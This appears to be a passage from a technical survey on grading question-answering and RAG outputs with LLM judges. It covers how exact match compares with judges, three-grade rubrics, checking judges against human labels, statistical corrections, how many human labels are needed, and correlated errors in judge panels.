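The judge's scores rose when models received more documents from different genres, such as news and blogs. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they went from 72.6% with one document to 87.8% with five. But models also wrote longer answers when they received more documents, and EM fell in every condition, so EM alone would have suggested that the extra documents did harm.

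The judge never rejected an answer that passed EM, but this is less informative than it seems, because the judge was prompted to accept, when in doubt, any answer that contains the reference, and every answer that passes EM does. Ross and colleagues also report no human labels for these answers, so the share of the 32.0% that was correct is unknown.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) provides better evidence. In its pilot study, people judged 115 answers correct and 26 incorrect. Exact match accepted 67 answers, all correct, and rejected 74, of which 48 (about two thirds) were also correct. Containment reduced the mistaken rejections to 19 but accepted two wrong answers.

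Twenty-six wrong answers are too few to show that EM almost never accepts one, but a second sample supports that claim. It contains 384 answers that five systems, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and New Bing, gave to questions from NQ and TriviaQA. For each grader, Feng and colleagues report the average score on wrong answers (lenient error) and the average shortfall from full marks on right answers (strict error). If a grader only accepts or rejects, these are its false-accept and false-reject rates.

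| Grader | Lenient error | Strict error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 |
| Token F1 | 0.069 | 0.666 |
| Containment | 0.058 | 0.284 |
| BEM | 0.395 | 0.153 |
| LLM judge, yes or no | 0.027 | 0.198 |

Exact match (EM) rejected 42% of correct answers in the pilot and 82% in the second sample, although the algorithm was the same, probably because the systems in the second sample wrote more full sentences. EM's false-reject rate therefore depends on the answers being scored, and a rate measured on one set is a poor guide to the rate on another.

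The LLM judge rejects far fewer correct answers than EM and accepts only slightly more wrong ones. It still rejects about a fifth of correct answers, partly because it compares them only with the reference answers, which may be incomplete or out of date. Feng and colleagues reduced the strict error (correct answers rejected) to 0.082 with a grader that also uses retrieved facts, though its lenient error (wrong answers accepted) was higher, at 0.073.

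An agent benchmark can often test both whether a judge accepts correct work and whether it rejects incorrect work. If the task is to save the correct total to a file, a program can check whether the total is there, and either result is good evidence about the agent's work. EM provides such evidence only when it accepts an answer. A judge should accept nearly everything that EM accepts, and a developer can test this on thousands of answers without human labels. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, the InstructGPT judge rejected only two correct answers that had passed EM, both to list questions.

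Passing this test is weak evidence that a judge is accurate, however, because the test includes only the easiest correct answers and a judge that accepted everything would pass. EM provides no comparable set of wrong answers, so it can't be used to estimate a judge's true negative rate. Even the answers EM accepts are only as reliable as the references, and Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions have some problem, such as ambiguity or sources that contradict each other.

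Using EM labels in place of human ones can also reverse a decision. Feng and colleagues compared the confidence that models stated in their answers with adjusted versions of it, using the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness. On the pilot answers, the adjusted versions scored 0.239 points better under EM labels but 0.103 points worse under human labels. Whenever EM wrongly rejected a correct answer, the less confident version got the better score. A repeat with new questions found the same reversal, but the adjusted versions were only 0.017 points worse under human labels, a difference that may have been due to chance.

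### Three grades instead of two

A system that answers wrongly and one that admits ignorance both score zero under EM. SimpleQA separates them with three grades:

- An answer is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it.
- It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference in any way, even with a hedge such as "I think".
- It is not attempted if it does not fully give the reference but does not contradict it either.

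Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers, 100 from each grade, and disagreed with the judge on two. They do not present this as a formal study, and the error rate is low partly because they designed the questions to be easy to grade, each with a single indisputable answer. In a separate check, a person answered 1,000 of the questions. The judge rejected 56 of those answers, and 15 of the rejections, more than a quarter, were mistakes.

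The definitions don't settle how to grade the less specific answer, "1934". It omits the month but doesn't contradict it, which suggests "not attempted". But the prompt's examples mark "Malia" as incorrect when the question asks for the names of both of Barack Obama's daughters. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing context in a model's parameters, uses a shorter version of the prompt that removes some of the doubt. This version grades incomplete answers as incorrect and reserves the third grade for refusals, expressions of ignorance and answers too vague to make a factual claim.

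Human raters may be more lenient than an LLM judge using either prompt. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark for legal questions, an LLM judge rejected 15% of the answers that human raters accepted, but accepted only about 3% of those they rejected. Some of the answers it rejected were consistent with the facts but underspecified.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had SimpleQA's judge grade each answer ten times with increased randomness, then read the answers whose grades varied most. These included correct answers with extra information, approximate numbers, claims that the information did not exist, and soft refusals. This is an easy way to find difficult cases for people to label, but it misses errors that the judge makes every time.

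The revised rules from Haas and colleagues give an acceptable range for many numerical answers. If the reference answer is 8,282 volunteers, for example, 8,333 used to be incorrect and is now correct. An answer that lists several candidates now counts as not attempted unless it commits to one. "July 1934 or April 1906" is incorrect under the original SimpleQA rules, not attempted under the revised ones, and correct under those of Ross and colleagues.

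Such a change can alter a system's score even if its answers stay the same. SimpleQA's main metric, also called an F-score, combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly:

F-score = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + 2 × incorrect + not attempted)

A system with 40 correct answers, 50 incorrect and 10 not attempted scores 0.42. If a new rule moves ten responses that list candidate answers from "incorrect" to "not attempted", the score rises to 0.44.

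The metric also rewards guessing. Wei and colleagues point out that a model gains by guessing whenever it is at least 50% sure. The formula implies a lower threshold, very close to half the current F-score. At an F-score of 0.4, for example, a guess with a 25% chance of being right raises the expected score. Wei and colleagues suggest subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer instead.

### Lists and refusals

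Answering a question that asks for a list is different from giving a list of guesses. In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) studied 9,045 list questions whose answers have three to ten items. They found that judging the whole list at once correlated poorly with human evaluation, because the judge tended to accept a list if most of its items looked plausible.

To grade a list answer, evaluators can pair each item in the system's list with at most one reference item, choosing the pairs that share the most words overall. A judge then grades each pair, and any unpaired item in the system's list counts as wrong. The results give a precision and a recall for the list, so invented and missing items both lower the score. This method can fail when a correct alias shares no words with its reference, because the alias may end up in the wrong pair and the judge then never compares the two. Evaluators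 of long answers use a related method that checks for nuggets, the single facts that a good answer should contain.

Refusals need separate treatment, and a benchmark needs both answerable and unanswerable questions to test them, because the same refusal can be right for one question and wrong for another. In *LIT-RAGBench*, declining to answer is the right response to 60 of the 114 questions, mostly because the documents lack the necessary evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at recognising these 60 questions, with 95.0% correct in Japanese and 96.7% in English. But it also declined 14.8% of the answerable questions in Japanese and 37.0% in English.

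*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses two judge prompts for this reason. Half of its 1,188 questions are answerable, and the judge grades responses to these with a version of the SimpleQA rules. The other half concern unknown facts, rest on a false premise or lack necessary context. For these, the judge uses a second prompt and decides only whether the response is an abstention, which is defined broadly. "Tigers do not lay eggs" counts as an abstention when the question is how many eggs they lay, and so does asking which Georgia someone means when they ask for its capital.

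Three judges graded the same responses from GPT-4o-mini. Pairs of judges agreed on average on 89.4% of grades for answers and 92.3% for abstentions. The default judge agreed less often with a single human annotator, on 84 of 100 responses to unanswerable questions. The judge labelled roughly half of GPT-4o-mini's responses to such questions as abstentions, so chance agreement would be about 50% and kappa about 0.68.

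In 10 of the 16 disagreements, the judge labelled the response an abstention and the annotator did not. Xie and colleagues consider this bias acceptable because it does not systematically favour any model. Their sample can't support that claim because every response came from GPT-4o-mini, which was also the judge. A split of ten to six could easily arise by chance. Still, it suggests that the judges may share a broader definition of abstention than the annotator's, which agreement among the judges would not reveal.

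### What a human validation sample must cover

A random sample of answers may be mostly short and correct, and almost any grader does well on those. To validate a judge, people also need to label the kinds of answers on which graders disagree. These include aliases and paraphrases, full sentences with extra claims, answers more or less specific than the reference, and numbers that are close to the reference or in another unit. LIT-RAGBench, for example, marks "500 MB" wrong when the question asks for gigabytes and the reference is "0.5 GB". The sample also needs lists of guesses, complete and incomplete answers to list questions, and refusals of answerable and unanswerable questions. Fluent wrong answers need particular attention because EM cannot label them.

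For each form, the annotators' instructions and the judge's prompt should contain the same rule.

Feng and colleagues show how to include difficult answers without distorting the estimates. Of 998 answers, they labelled all 167 on which their grader disagreed with at least one of three LLM judges, plus 233 chosen at random from the remaining 831. They gave the randomly chosen answers more weight to represent the unlabelled ones. A QA developer could do the same, labelling the answers on which EM and the judge disagree and a random sample of those that both reject.

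The annotators' instructions also determine what the judge's accuracy means. Feng and colleagues showed their annotators only the question and the answer, and had them look up the facts. They estimate that about 30% of the sampled answers marked incorrect by the dataset's reference-based labels are factually correct. Annotators who work from the reference alone would reject many of these answers, and a judge that sees the same reference would agree with them.

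## Checking and correcting a judge against human labels

Developers can use human labels to test whether a judge agrees with people closely enough and to correct its scores, which is usually necessary even if the judge passes the test.

### Fifty-four judges and three annotators

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 language models as judges of 1,994 answers. The questions came from six datasets of similar size, covering reading comprehension, multi-hop questions, conversations, technical support, PDFs and corporate documents. Four open models wrote the answers from memory, from retrieved passages or from the correct passages.

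Three annotators compared every answer with a reference and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. They started the main task only after reaching 80% accuracy in a pilot of 350 tasks. The LLM judges scored answers the same way, but with two prompts that present the reference and the answer in opposite orders. Averaging the two scores reduces any bias towards the text that comes first.

The test has two steps. In the first, a judge's scores must have a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average of the three annotators' scores, and 36 judges managed this. The second step uses Cohen's kappa. Han and colleagues calculate the judge's kappa with each annotator separately and average the results. This avoids the advantage that ClawTrack's judge gained from a comparison with averaged human scores. They then compare the judge with the annotators, whose average kappa with one another was 0.801:

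z = (judge's average kappa − humans' average kappa) / standard deviation of the humans' kappas

A judge counts as "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and as "super-consistent" if z is above 1. Of the judges tested, 23 were human-like and four were super-consistent, so 27 passed both steps.

The argument for the second step is that correlation does not measure how strict a judge is. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that scores answers 0.3 points too low. Its correlation with human scores could be 0.95 while its kappa is only 0.45.

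However, their results contain no judge like this. The 27 judges that passed are the 27 with the highest correlations, so a correlation threshold of 0.825 would have selected the same judges without kappa. The argument is still sound, and the two CoMPASS judges are a real example.

The z-score is not robust, partly because its standard deviation is calculated from only three numbers, one for each pair of the three annotators. The number of judges that pass also depends on the cut-off, with 18 passing if z must be above −0.5 and 33 if it must be above −1.96. In addition, the published formula doesn't reproduce some of the published scores. Llama 3.1 70B has a kappa of 0.798, slightly below the human average, which should make its z-score negative, but the published z-score is +0.61. Han and colleagues mention a human average that changes with the judge being tested, which may explain the discrepancy,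 but their formula includes only pairs of humans.

They suggest that super-consistent judges are either more reliable than people or blind to nuance. These four judges have kappas of 0.804 to 0.813, so there is little to explain. A good judge should also agree with human annotators more often than they agree with each other. Suppose two annotators each label 90% of answers correctly on a yes/no task and make independent errors. They agree with each other on 82% of answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but a perfect judge agrees with each of them on 90%.

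A QA developer can reuse most of this design, but the ranking of judges dates from 2025 and needs to be repeated. Newer or generally more capable models don't always rank higher. Llama 3 70B had a kappa of 0.811, while the much newer GPT-5 chat model had 0.720 and failed the second step.

### Correcting with the judge's two error rates

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge that agrees with people on 95% of answers can still overstate or understate a system's accuracy by five percentage points. If it overstates one system's accuracy and understates another's, it can rank them in the wrong order even when their true scores differ by almost ten points. A developer needs to know the direction of these errors to correct them.

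The true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR) provide it. A judge accepts right answers at the TPR and wrong answers at 1 − TNR, so:

accepted rate = true rate × TPR + (1 − true rate) × (1 − TNR)

Grouping the terms that contain the true rate gives:

accepted rate = true rate × (TPR + TNR − 1) + (1 − TNR)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (accepted rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

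Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

Suppose a judge accepts 70% of a system's answers and has a TPR of 0.96. If its TNR is 0.80, the corrected accuracy is 0.50 / 0.76, or 65.8%. If its TNR is 0.90, the corrected accuracy is 0.60 / 0.86, or 69.8%. A developer might measure a TNR of 0.90 on one-word answers and apply it to paragraphs, where the true TNR is 0.80. The corrected score would then be four points too high, which is almost the same error as in the uncorrected 70%.

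The denominator, TPR + TNR − 1, is called Youden's J. It determines how much of a real difference between systems shows up in the judge's scores. With a J of 0.76, two systems whose accuracy differs by 10 points differ by only 7.6 points in accepted rate. Dividing by J restores the full difference but magnifies the sampling error. A judge with a J near 0 accepts right and wrong answers about equally often, so the formula can't give a useful estimate of accuracy.

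Uncertainty about the TNR can outweigh all the other uncertainty in the corrected accuracy. If the 0.80 comes from a sample of five wrong answers, four of which the judge rejected, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.96. The corrected accuracy could then range from under 25% to about 72%. Running the judge on more answers doesn't help much. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, this reduces the uncertainty in the accepted rate but not the uncertainty from the human labels.

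Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that includes both kinds of uncertainty. They simulated a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7, using 1,000 test answers and 200 human labels. At most levels of true accuracy, intervals based on the raw share of answers the judge accepted almost never contained the true value. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

### Correcting with the average gap

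Prediction-powered inference reaches a corrected score without estimating the two rates:

estimate = judge's average score on all answers + average of (human score − judge score) on the labelled answers

Suppose the judge accepts 7,000 of 10,000 answers, and people label a random 200 of the 10,000. They find 132 right and 68 wrong. The judge wrongly rejects five of the 132 and wrongly accepts 14 of the 68, so it accepts 127 + 14 = 141 of the 200. The human acceptance rate minus the judge's is (132 − 141) / 200, or −4.5 points, so the corrected estimate of accuracy is 70 − 4.5 = 65.5%.

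The same labels give a TPR of 127/132 and a TNR of 54/68, so both corrections can be compared with the human labels alone:

| Method | Estimated accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | 66.0% | ± 6.6 points |
| Formula with TPR and TNR | 65.3% | ± 5.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 65.5% | ± 4.3 points |

The prediction-powered interval is the narrowest here because the method also uses the share of right answers in the labelled sample, which the other formula ignores. PPI++, a refinement, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts correlate poorly with human labels. With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than one based on the human labels alone.

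*ARES* (2023) applied prediction-powered inference to RAG evaluation, using a few human labels to correct estimates based on a judge's scores. It fine-tuned small language models on synthetic questions and answers to judge context relevance, faithfulness and answer relevance. On datasets from three benchmark collections, it ranked RAG systems better than RAGAS, an existing automated framework. Developers can now use the same estimator with a prompted general model instead of training a judge. For a panel of judges, they can regress the human labels on the judges' scores.

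### When the graded system changes

Prediction-powered inference requires labelled answers that are representative of the answers under evaluation. The formula with TPR and TNR has a weaker requirement, because the share of right answers can differ between the two sets. Suppose the judge above, with a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.80, grades a new system that is right 90% of the time. The judge accepts 88.4% of the answers, and the formula recovers the true 90%. Adding the old gap of −4.5 points would instead give 83.9%, which is further from the true value than the uncorrected 88.4%.

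*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's error rates can differ between systems, so rates measured once may not hold for every system. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The table shows estimates of Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

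| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead | Math | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| TPR/TNR formula, one shared set of labels | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| TPR/TNR formula, separate labels for each system | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each system | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the shared correction turned a real lead into a 33-point deficit, with a confidence interval from −49 to −19. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's, so one set of error rates could not describe both. Using separate rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval, from −64 to +53, was too wide to show which model led. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead.

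Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between the two values, each with a confidence interval. This check would have revealed the problem in biology but not in math, where the shared correction made the comparison worse even though the interval for the difference included zero.

Judges that compare short answers with a reference usually do better than this. The error rates Feng and colleagues reported for their yes/no judge imply a J of about 0.78. A collapse like the one in biology is therefore less likely in factual QA. Smaller shifts are still likely when one system answers with names and another with paragraphs, and they matter when the systems have close scores.

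*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) provides similar evidence from agents. Human annotators and two judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, scored 242 customer-service conversations, about half from retail and half from telecom. One metric was the share of risky actions, such as cancellations, that the agent carried out only after the customer explicitly confirmed them.

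In conversations where the agent had no information about the user, the human score on this metric was 1.4 times GPT-4.1's score in retail and 5.5 times in telecom. Applying the retail factor to telecom would raise the judge's score from 0.18 to only 0.25, while the human score was 0.98. For turn efficiency, the ratio of human to judge scores was 0.85 in both domains, so the retail factor would have worked in telecom. A developer would have needed labels from both domains to know which factors carried over.

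Singh, Purwar and Srivastava propose a linear correction for each metric but do not fit or test it. They consider it better supported in retail, where human and judge scores correlated above 0.9 across ten metrics, than in telecom, where the correlations were 0.30 for GPT-4.1 and 0.59 for GPT-5. These correlations across metrics are only indirect evidence, because a correction for one metric depends on how its human and judge scores vary together across conversations.

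The human annotators sometimes disagreed. In one retail set-up, the three annotators' average scores for success after a speech-recognition error were 0.20, 0.26 and 0.65. A correction fitted to one annotator's scores would be wrong for another's. Annotators can disagree in the same way in RAG when they decide whether a cited passage supports a claim.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Correcting a judge with hundreds of human labels is useful only if it gives a better estimate than those labels alone. Dorner and colleagues proved that an unbiased method can increase the effective number of human labels by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts. This limit holds however many answers the judge grades.

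If a judge agrees with people on at least half the answers, but no more often than the system under evaluation is right, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5. The judge can then at most halve the number of human labels needed.

For example, suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge makes ten errors. The judge is most useful if it rejects all ten wrong answers and ten right ones. Every acceptance is then reliable, but a rejected answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, so people still have to check the rejections. Here ρ² is 0.44, and 100 human labels with the judge are worth 180 without it. If the judge's ten errors are instead accepting the ten wrong answers, it accepts everything and adds no information.

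The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering, as it often is with a reference answer. The judge with a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.80 agrees with people on about 90% of the answers from a system that is right 66% of the time, and a set of human labels can be worth up to 2.6 times as many. For a system that is right 95% of the time, the same judge agrees on about 95% of answers, but the factor falls to about 1.6. The judge therefore saves less human labeling as systems improve, even if its TPR and TNR stay the same.

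Dorner and colleagues ran experiments on MMLU, another multiple-choice benchmark, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot replies. They found possible gains below a factor of two in nearly every case, and the exceptions involved judges grading clearly weaker models. The models they tested are now old, but the proof does not depend on which models a developer uses.

The formula with TPR and TNR can be less precise than human labels alone. Lee and colleagues derive a condition that must hold for it to be more precise. If the two rates are equal, the condition implies that both must exceed about 0.85, whatever the system's accuracy. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbot replies, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

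*The RAT* tested the value of extra judge labels on RAG answers. It started with 200 labelled HotpotQA questions, answered by a system built on the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, then added GPT-4o mini's verdicts on 500 or 5,000 more questions. A Bayesian model accounted for the judge's errors.

| Added judge labels | Average error in estimated accuracy | Width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
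| 0 | 2.3 points | 12.5 points |
| 500 | 2.4 points | 11.8 points |
| 5,000 | 2.3 points | 11.5 points |

Interval width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so the 5,000 judge labels narrowed the interval about as much as 35 more human labels would have. This is close to the theoretical maximum of about 42. The maximum is low because the judge accepted 88% of right answers but also 43% of wrong ones, which gives a squared correlation with the human labels (ρ²) of about 0.17.

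The experiment probably understates what a good judge can add, because its labels for answer correctness came from exact, case-sensitive string matching against HotpotQA's references rather than from human verdicts. Some of the answers that the judge accepted but the labels marked wrong may have been correct answers written differently. The judge also graded relevance without seeing a reference answer, so its 43% false-accept rate includes both real mistakes and disagreements that arose because the judge and the labels defined a good answer differently.

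### What to reuse and how many answers to label

The sampling procedure for agent benchmarks also applies to QA. Developers draw answers at random from each system. Two people label each sampled answer without seeing the judge's verdict, the system's name or each other's labels, and a third settles disagreements. Developers can then use the labels in either correction formula.

Double labelling matters most for the true negative rate (TNR), the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. A good system gives few wrong answers, so a few labelling errors can change the measured TNR a lot. Suppose a system gives 95 right answers and five wrong ones, and the judge rejects four of the five. If an annotator mislabels two right answers as wrong, and the judge accepts both, the measured TNR falls from 80% to 57% (four of seven).

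The TPR, TNR and average gap need rechecking whenever the judge, its prompt, the graded system or the form of the answers changes. A developer who replaces the judge can keep the human labels and only has to run the new judge on the same answers. A new system or answer format requires new labels.

When answer formats differ, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the judge's error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group's results and then combining them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its estimator for judges whose accuracy varies with the type of output.

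The number of labels each format needs depends mainly on how often the judge and people disagree. For yes/no grades and prediction-powered inference, a good approximation is:

labels needed = 4 × disagreement rate / (margin of error)²

A developer can label 50 answers of each format, count the judge's disagreements with those labels and then use the formula. The formula becomes unreliable when it predicts only a few disagreements, so 100 labels is a sensible minimum.

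| Disagreement in the pilot | Labels for ± 5 points | Labels for ± 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 (the minimum) | 220 |
| 10% | 160 | 440 |
| 20% | 320 | 890 |

Single names and dates will often belong in the first row, and paragraphs with extra claims in the second or third. The pilot gives only a rough estimate of the disagreement rate, since five disagreements in 50 are compatible with a true rate from 4% to 21%. The estimate is worth recalculating after the first 100 labels. A wider margin is acceptable for rare formats. If lists make up a fifth of the answers, a five-point error on lists moves the overall score by only one point.

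A developer who wants to report the TNR itself needs enough wrong answers in the labelled sample, roughly 60 to measure a TNR of about 0.80 to within ten points. Finding 60 means labelling about 180 answers at random if a third are wrong, but 1,200 if only 5% are. Labelling more of the answers that the judge rejects finds wrong answers faster, but the developer then has to weight the labels as Feng and colleagues did.

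Such precision is often unnecessary for strong systems. With a J of 0.76, a ten-point error in the TNR shifts the corrected accuracy by about 4.5 points when 66% of answers are right, but by only 0.7 points when 95% are right. In the 95% case, an error in the TPR matters far more. The allocation rule from Lee and colleagues therefore puts about five right answers in the human-labeled sample for each wrong one when the judge accepts 92% of answers, and nearly equal numbers when it accepts 70%.

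RAG developers also have to choose between labelling answers and labelling retrieved documents. *The RAT* compared the two for estimating how often a system behaves appropriately, meaning that it answers correctly when the documents are sufficient and declines when they are not. The experiment added 500 labels to 100 fully labelled questions for a system built on Qwen3.5 9B. The 95% interval was 10.5 points wide when the extra labels covered only the documents and 13.2 points wide when they covered only the answers. For estimating plain accuracy, the interval was 15.0 points wide with the document labels and 7.5 points wide with the answer labels.

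## What a panel of judges adds when the judges make the same mistakes

A panel helps only if its judges tend to be wrong about different answers, and agreement between them can't show that they are. The average correlation of 0.81 between ClawTrack's four judges, for example, could come from shared accuracy, shared mistakes or both. Telling these apart requires human labels, because without them a mistake that every judge makes looks the same as a correct unanimous verdict.

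### Three small judges and GPT-4

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed using three smaller models from different companies in place of GPT-4, then the usual judge: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. They tested the panel mostly on question answering. Each judge compared an answer with the reference and replied "True" or "False", and the majority decided.

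The graded systems answered questions from NQ, TriviaQA and HotpotQA using retrieved Wikipedia passages. They also worked as search agents on some HotpotQA questions and on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that each take several searches. Professional annotators labelled whether each of 3,133 answers contained the meaning of the reference answer. The table shows each judge's kappa with the human labels.

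| Dataset | Average of the three judges | Best of the three | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 0.736 | 0.749 (Haiku) | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.885 | 0.902 (Command R) | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.840 | 0.873 (Haiku) | 0.867 |
| HotpotQA, search agents | 0.854 | 0.886 (Command R) | 0.871 |
| Bamboogle | 0.876 | 0.898 (Haiku) | 0.896 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets where both graded the answers, at less than a seventh of the cost. It also beat its average member on every dataset, but it beat its best member on only two, by margins that could be due to chance. Still, the best member varied by dataset. Haiku alone would have averaged 0.853 across the datasets, compared with 0.861 for the panel.

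The panel also reduced self-preference. On Bamboogle, each model that served as a judge graded its own answers more generously than the other judges did. Across the graded systems, the gap between the panel's accuracy score and the human score had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 when GPT-3.5 was the judge.

GPT-4's poor result came partly from the prompt. Verga and colleagues suspected that the model was using its own knowledge when it only had to compare two texts. A new prompt with an instruction not to overthink raised GPT-4's kappa on NQ from 0.627 to 0.725. The same prompt reduced GPT-3.5's kappa to 0.509 and the panel's from 0.763 to 0.699, while Haiku alone reached 0.757. In a panel of three, one poor judge casts the deciding vote whenever the other two disagree. A developer who changes the prompt therefore needs to recheck each member as well as the panel.

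### Counting effective votes

Suppose two judges each misgrade 10 of the same 100 answers. If their errors are independent, there should be about one answer that both misgrade. If there are four or five, their errors have a correlation of about 0.39.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses this correlation to calculate how many independent judges would carry as much information as a given panel. The formula comes from survey sampling, where it accounts for respondents who resemble one another. For a panel of k judges:

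effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean error correlation)

Averaging k errors divides their variance by k if the errors are independent, but by a smaller number, the effective votes given by the formula, if they are correlated. Three judges provide 3 / 1.78, or about 1.7, effective votes with a correlation of 0.39, and 3 / 1.2, or 2.5, with a correlation of 0.1. As a panel grows, its effective votes approach 1 divided by the correlation, so judges with a correlation of 0.39 can never provide more than about 2.6.

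The number of effective votes doesn't directly give a panel's accuracy, but *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tests a model that predicts the accuracy of a majority vote. In this model, each item has its own probability of being misjudged, and the judges err independently at that rate. They share mistakes because an item that is hard for one judge is hard for all of them. The probabilities follow a beta distribution whose shape depends on the judges' average accuracy and the correlation between their errors.

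The experiment sampled verdicts from one judge repeatedly and took the majority. For each pair of answers in two datasets, LLMBar and PandaLM, the judge picked the better one. Predictions that assumed independent errors missed the observed accuracy by a median of 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM. Predictions that included the correlation between errors missed it by a median of 0.8 and 0.4 points, respectively.

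The same model gives the following results for judges that each misgrade 10% of answers:

| Judges | Error correlation | Effective votes | Wrong majority verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.0 | 10.0% |
| 3 | 0 | 3.0 | 2.8% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 4.7% |
| 3 | 0.39 | 1.7 | 8.1% |
| 9 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 1.7% |
| 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 6.9% |

A panel of three judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 makes fewer mistakes than a panel of nine whose errors have a correlation of 0.39. Finding judges that err on different answers is therefore more useful than adding more judges.

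Asking the same model several times adds even less. On LLMBar, the error correlation between repeated verdicts was at least 0.94 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. Five verdicts were therefore worth about 1.0 independent votes for Qwen3 and 1.3 for MiniMax. The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of items with one vote and 48.2% with five.

### Nine judges and the best of the nine

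Kohli's panel had nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets in which 100 people had labelled each item. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations for what happened between two events. A verdict counted as an error if it differed from the most common human label.

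On MNLI, the mean correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges' votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes (95% confidence interval 2.07 to 2.31). The best single judge did about as well as the panel on MNLI and better on the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% (Qwen3-32B) |
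| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

The beta model fits these data closely. Given the judges' average accuracy on MNLI (67.5%) and their error correlation, it predicts that a majority will be right on about 71% of items, all nine judges will be right on 29%, and all nine will be wrong on 5%. The observed figures were 72%, 29% and 5%. If the judges had erred independently, the panel would have been right on about 94% of items, according to a simulation that Kohli adjusted for how much people disagreed about each item.

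Choosing judges from different companies did not make their errors independent. Errors were only slightly more correlated in pairs from the same model family than in other pairs, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Giving more accurate judges more weight did not help much. The best stable method of combining votes closed no more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges.

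Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they would have been with independent judges, who would almost never all have been wrong together. All nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them. On the other 681 items, the majority was right 63.1% of the time.

Disagreement among the judges still helps decide which items people should label. The panel made 280 errors on MNLI, and only 29 of them were unanimous. Having people label the 681 disputed items would correct the other 251. That is a lot of labelling, but judges usually disagree much less often when they compare short answers with a reference.

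### How far this applies to question answering

A claim in an answer is faithful if the retrieved passage entails it, so checking faithfulness is close to an entailment task with the passage as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. The judges all learned in training that Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes, so they may all accept that claim even if the passage mentions only one. Correlated errors therefore seem likely in faithfulness checks too.

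However, Kohli's items were unusually open to dispute. The sample had equal numbers of items with low, medium and high human disagreement, and at least 80% of annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the most disputed third. Some of these shared errors are reasonable readings that a minority of annotators also chose.

Ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation, though. On the 179 clearer items, the panel provided only 2.67 effective votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.30. On RewardBench, where judges choose between two replies and the correct choice is fixed in advance, the panel provided 1.99 effective votes. It was right on 92.7% of items, while the best single judge was right on 95.5%.

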